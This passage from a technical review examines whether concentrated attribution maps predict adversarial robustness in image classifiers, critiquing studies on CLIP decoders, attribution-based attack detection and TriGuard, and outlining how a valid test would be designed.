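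Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, found a case in which scale mattered more than the overall index. They trained decoders to match a person's brain scan to the picture the person was viewing, using either ordinary CLIP or versions trained against l_infinity attacks. To find which parts of the picture mattered, they masked patches and measured how much the match worsened. Across four people, the average Gini index was about 0.23 for ordinary CLIP and between 0.26 and 0.28 for FARE-4, the robust version with the highest index. Entropy, also on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.99 for all the models.

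Entropy on this scale is not very sensitive to concentration. In a 224 × 224 image, giving half the pixels no attribution and the others equal shares lowers it only to 0.94. The difference became clearer when Bok and colleagues merged pixels into larger regions. As the regions grew, entropy fell for the robust versions but stayed nearly constant for ordinary CLIP. The location of the attribution also changed a lot, and the overlap between the top 1% of pixels for ordinary CLIP and for any robust version averaged below 0.1.

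The study used masks up to 65 pixels wide and summed the results across several sizes, which smooths the map and keeps the pixel index low. It measured how well the decoders matched scans to pictures and did not test resistance to attack. The study is evidence that robust training changes where attribution lies, but it leaves open whether the small rise in the index is related to robustness.

### Attacked images rely on fewer pixels

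Concentration might still reveal an attack on a particular image. Raj, Jha and Jha (2019), in *Causal Neighborhood Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, proposed that a few pixels with high attribution cause an attacked image to be mislabeled. They used integrated gradients to compute each pixel's attribution, blacked out the pixels with the highest attribution and checked whether the label changed.

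| Images | Share of pixels masked | Label changed, unaltered | Label changed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four digital attacks | 20% | 19% | 53% to 72% |
| ImageNet, digital attacks | 0.4% | 33% | 71% to 97% |
| ImageNet, three kinds of patch | 0.4% | 33% | 98% to over 99% |

The separation is large, especially for patches. But when used as a detector, the method flags a third of unaltered ImageNet photographs. If one photograph in a hundred carries a patch, only about 3% of the photographs it flags have one. Masking only 0.1% of the pixels lowers the false-alarm rate to 18%.

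The experiment compares different images on the same classifier, so it can't show whether classifiers with concentrated attribution are less robust. A patch also confines the attacker's evidence to one place, so the concentration it causes reflects the shape of the attack.

For the digital attacks, the result may be due to the attacked images' closeness to the decision boundary rather than to concentrated attribution. The two attacks with the highest rates on ImageNet, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, search for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, so the attacked image tends to end up just beyond it, where almost any disturbance can change the label again. Masking the same number of random pixels would have distinguished between these explanations, but Raj and colleagues don't report that comparison.

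An attacker who knows about the detector can also try to change the attribution map. Myana and colleagues searched for small input changes that moved the attribution while keeping the predicted class. On ResNet-101, the changes they found moved the integrated-gradients map about three times as far as the most disruptive of 50 random changes. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can target the classifier and the attribution separately.

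### Entropy beside verified robustness

*TriGuard* comes closer to testing whether concentration of attribution can be used to judge robustness, because it compares classifiers. Mahato and colleagues trained five kinds of network on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a penalty on the entropy of the gradient. Across these 15 networks, the entropy of integrated gradients correlated at −0.45 with what they call adversarial error. Taken at face value, this correlation means that networks with more even attribution tended to make fewer errors under attack.

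The figures labelled adversarial error can't be error rates over all test images. ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 gets only 57.4% of unaltered images right, yet its adversarial error is listed as 0.00% under attacks of up to 0.3 per pixel. An attack can't lower the error rate from 43% to zero. Elsewhere Mahato and colleagues list the quantity as accuracy under attack, which would make much more sense for networks without adversarial training. If the column contains that accuracy, the correlation means that more even attribution went with less robustness, not more.

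The evidence is weak under either reading. Among 15 unrelated networks, a correlation this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Based on averages calculated from the published results, about 92% of the variation in entropy is also between data sets.

| Data | Average entropy | Equal shares that would give this entropy | Correlation with "adversarial error" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.42 | about 80 inputs | −0.31 |
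| Fashion-MNIST | 5.69 | about 300 inputs | −0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.35 | about 1,560 inputs | 0.54 |

CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many inputs as MNIST digits and no black background, so the entropy mostly reflects which data set is used. Within single data sets the correlation changes sign, but five networks per data set are too few to make any of the three values reliable.

Entropy didn't track verified robustness either. Of the 15 networks, 11 passed a check that combines an attack with a simplified calculation of bounds. On CIFAR-10, the two networks that passed had entropies of 7.35 and 7.36, while networks with entropies of 7.27 and 7.40 failed. Only one network, a small convolutional network on MNIST, passed CROWN-IBP, a stricter method that computes valid bounds. It had the highest entropy of the five MNIST networks, but one success is too few for a comparison, and Mahato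 and colleagues attribute the failures of deeper networks partly to the verifier's difficulty with their structure.

The entropy penalty didn't control entropy reliably. It should have made the gradients sparser, but in the small MNIST network the entropy of integrated gradients rose from 4.47 to 5.29 as the penalty grew. Across the 12 networks trained both with and without the penalty, entropy rose in six and fell in six.

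### What a valid test would need

Anyone testing whether concentration predicts robustness has to specify the kind of change the classifier should withstand. In the ten-input example, the classifier with the more concentrated gradient is more robust to dense changes but less robust to sparse ones, so a single "robustness" column couldn't show both results. The units of attribution should also match what the attacker can change. They should be single pixels if the attacker can change any pixel, blocks if the attacker uses a sticker, and only the features that can be added if the attacker is a malware author who can't remove any.

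The tester should compute the attribution of the margin and also has to record the margin's size, because the inputs' shares of the attribution don't show it. For example, the correlations for malware detectors may only reflect higher starting scores.

Attribution maps also have to account for input changes as large as the attacker can make. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, show why the local gradient isn't enough. In a ReLU network, it can be perpendicular to a boundary segment's extension into a region where the real boundary doesn't follow it. They instead take the gradient at the nearest point where the decision changes, or use that point as the baseline for integrated gradients. This describes a real boundary, but finding the nearest point exactly is NP-hard, and a tester who has found it already knows the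 l_2 robustness of that decision. Replacing inputs with values the attacker could choose takes less computation. The tester should replace groups of inputs as well as single ones, since removing any one of several redundant inputs can have no effect.

The comparison needs many classifiers of the same design, trained on the same data, and a direct attack on each to measure its robustness. The attack should be iterative, and the tester should repeat it without gradients and with larger budgets to catch gradient masking. With 15 classifiers, a correlation must exceed about 0.51 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level. The comparison should test whether the Gini index improves a prediction already based on the margin and the relevant norm of its gradient. If it doesn't, a designer can skip the index and use those two numbers.

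An attribution map can help a tester find attacks whether or not concentration correlates with robustness. The tester replaces the ten highest-ranked inputs with values an attacker could choose. If the decision changes, it isn't robust to changes in ten inputs, however concentrated the map is. If the decision stands, changing a different ten inputs might still overturn it.
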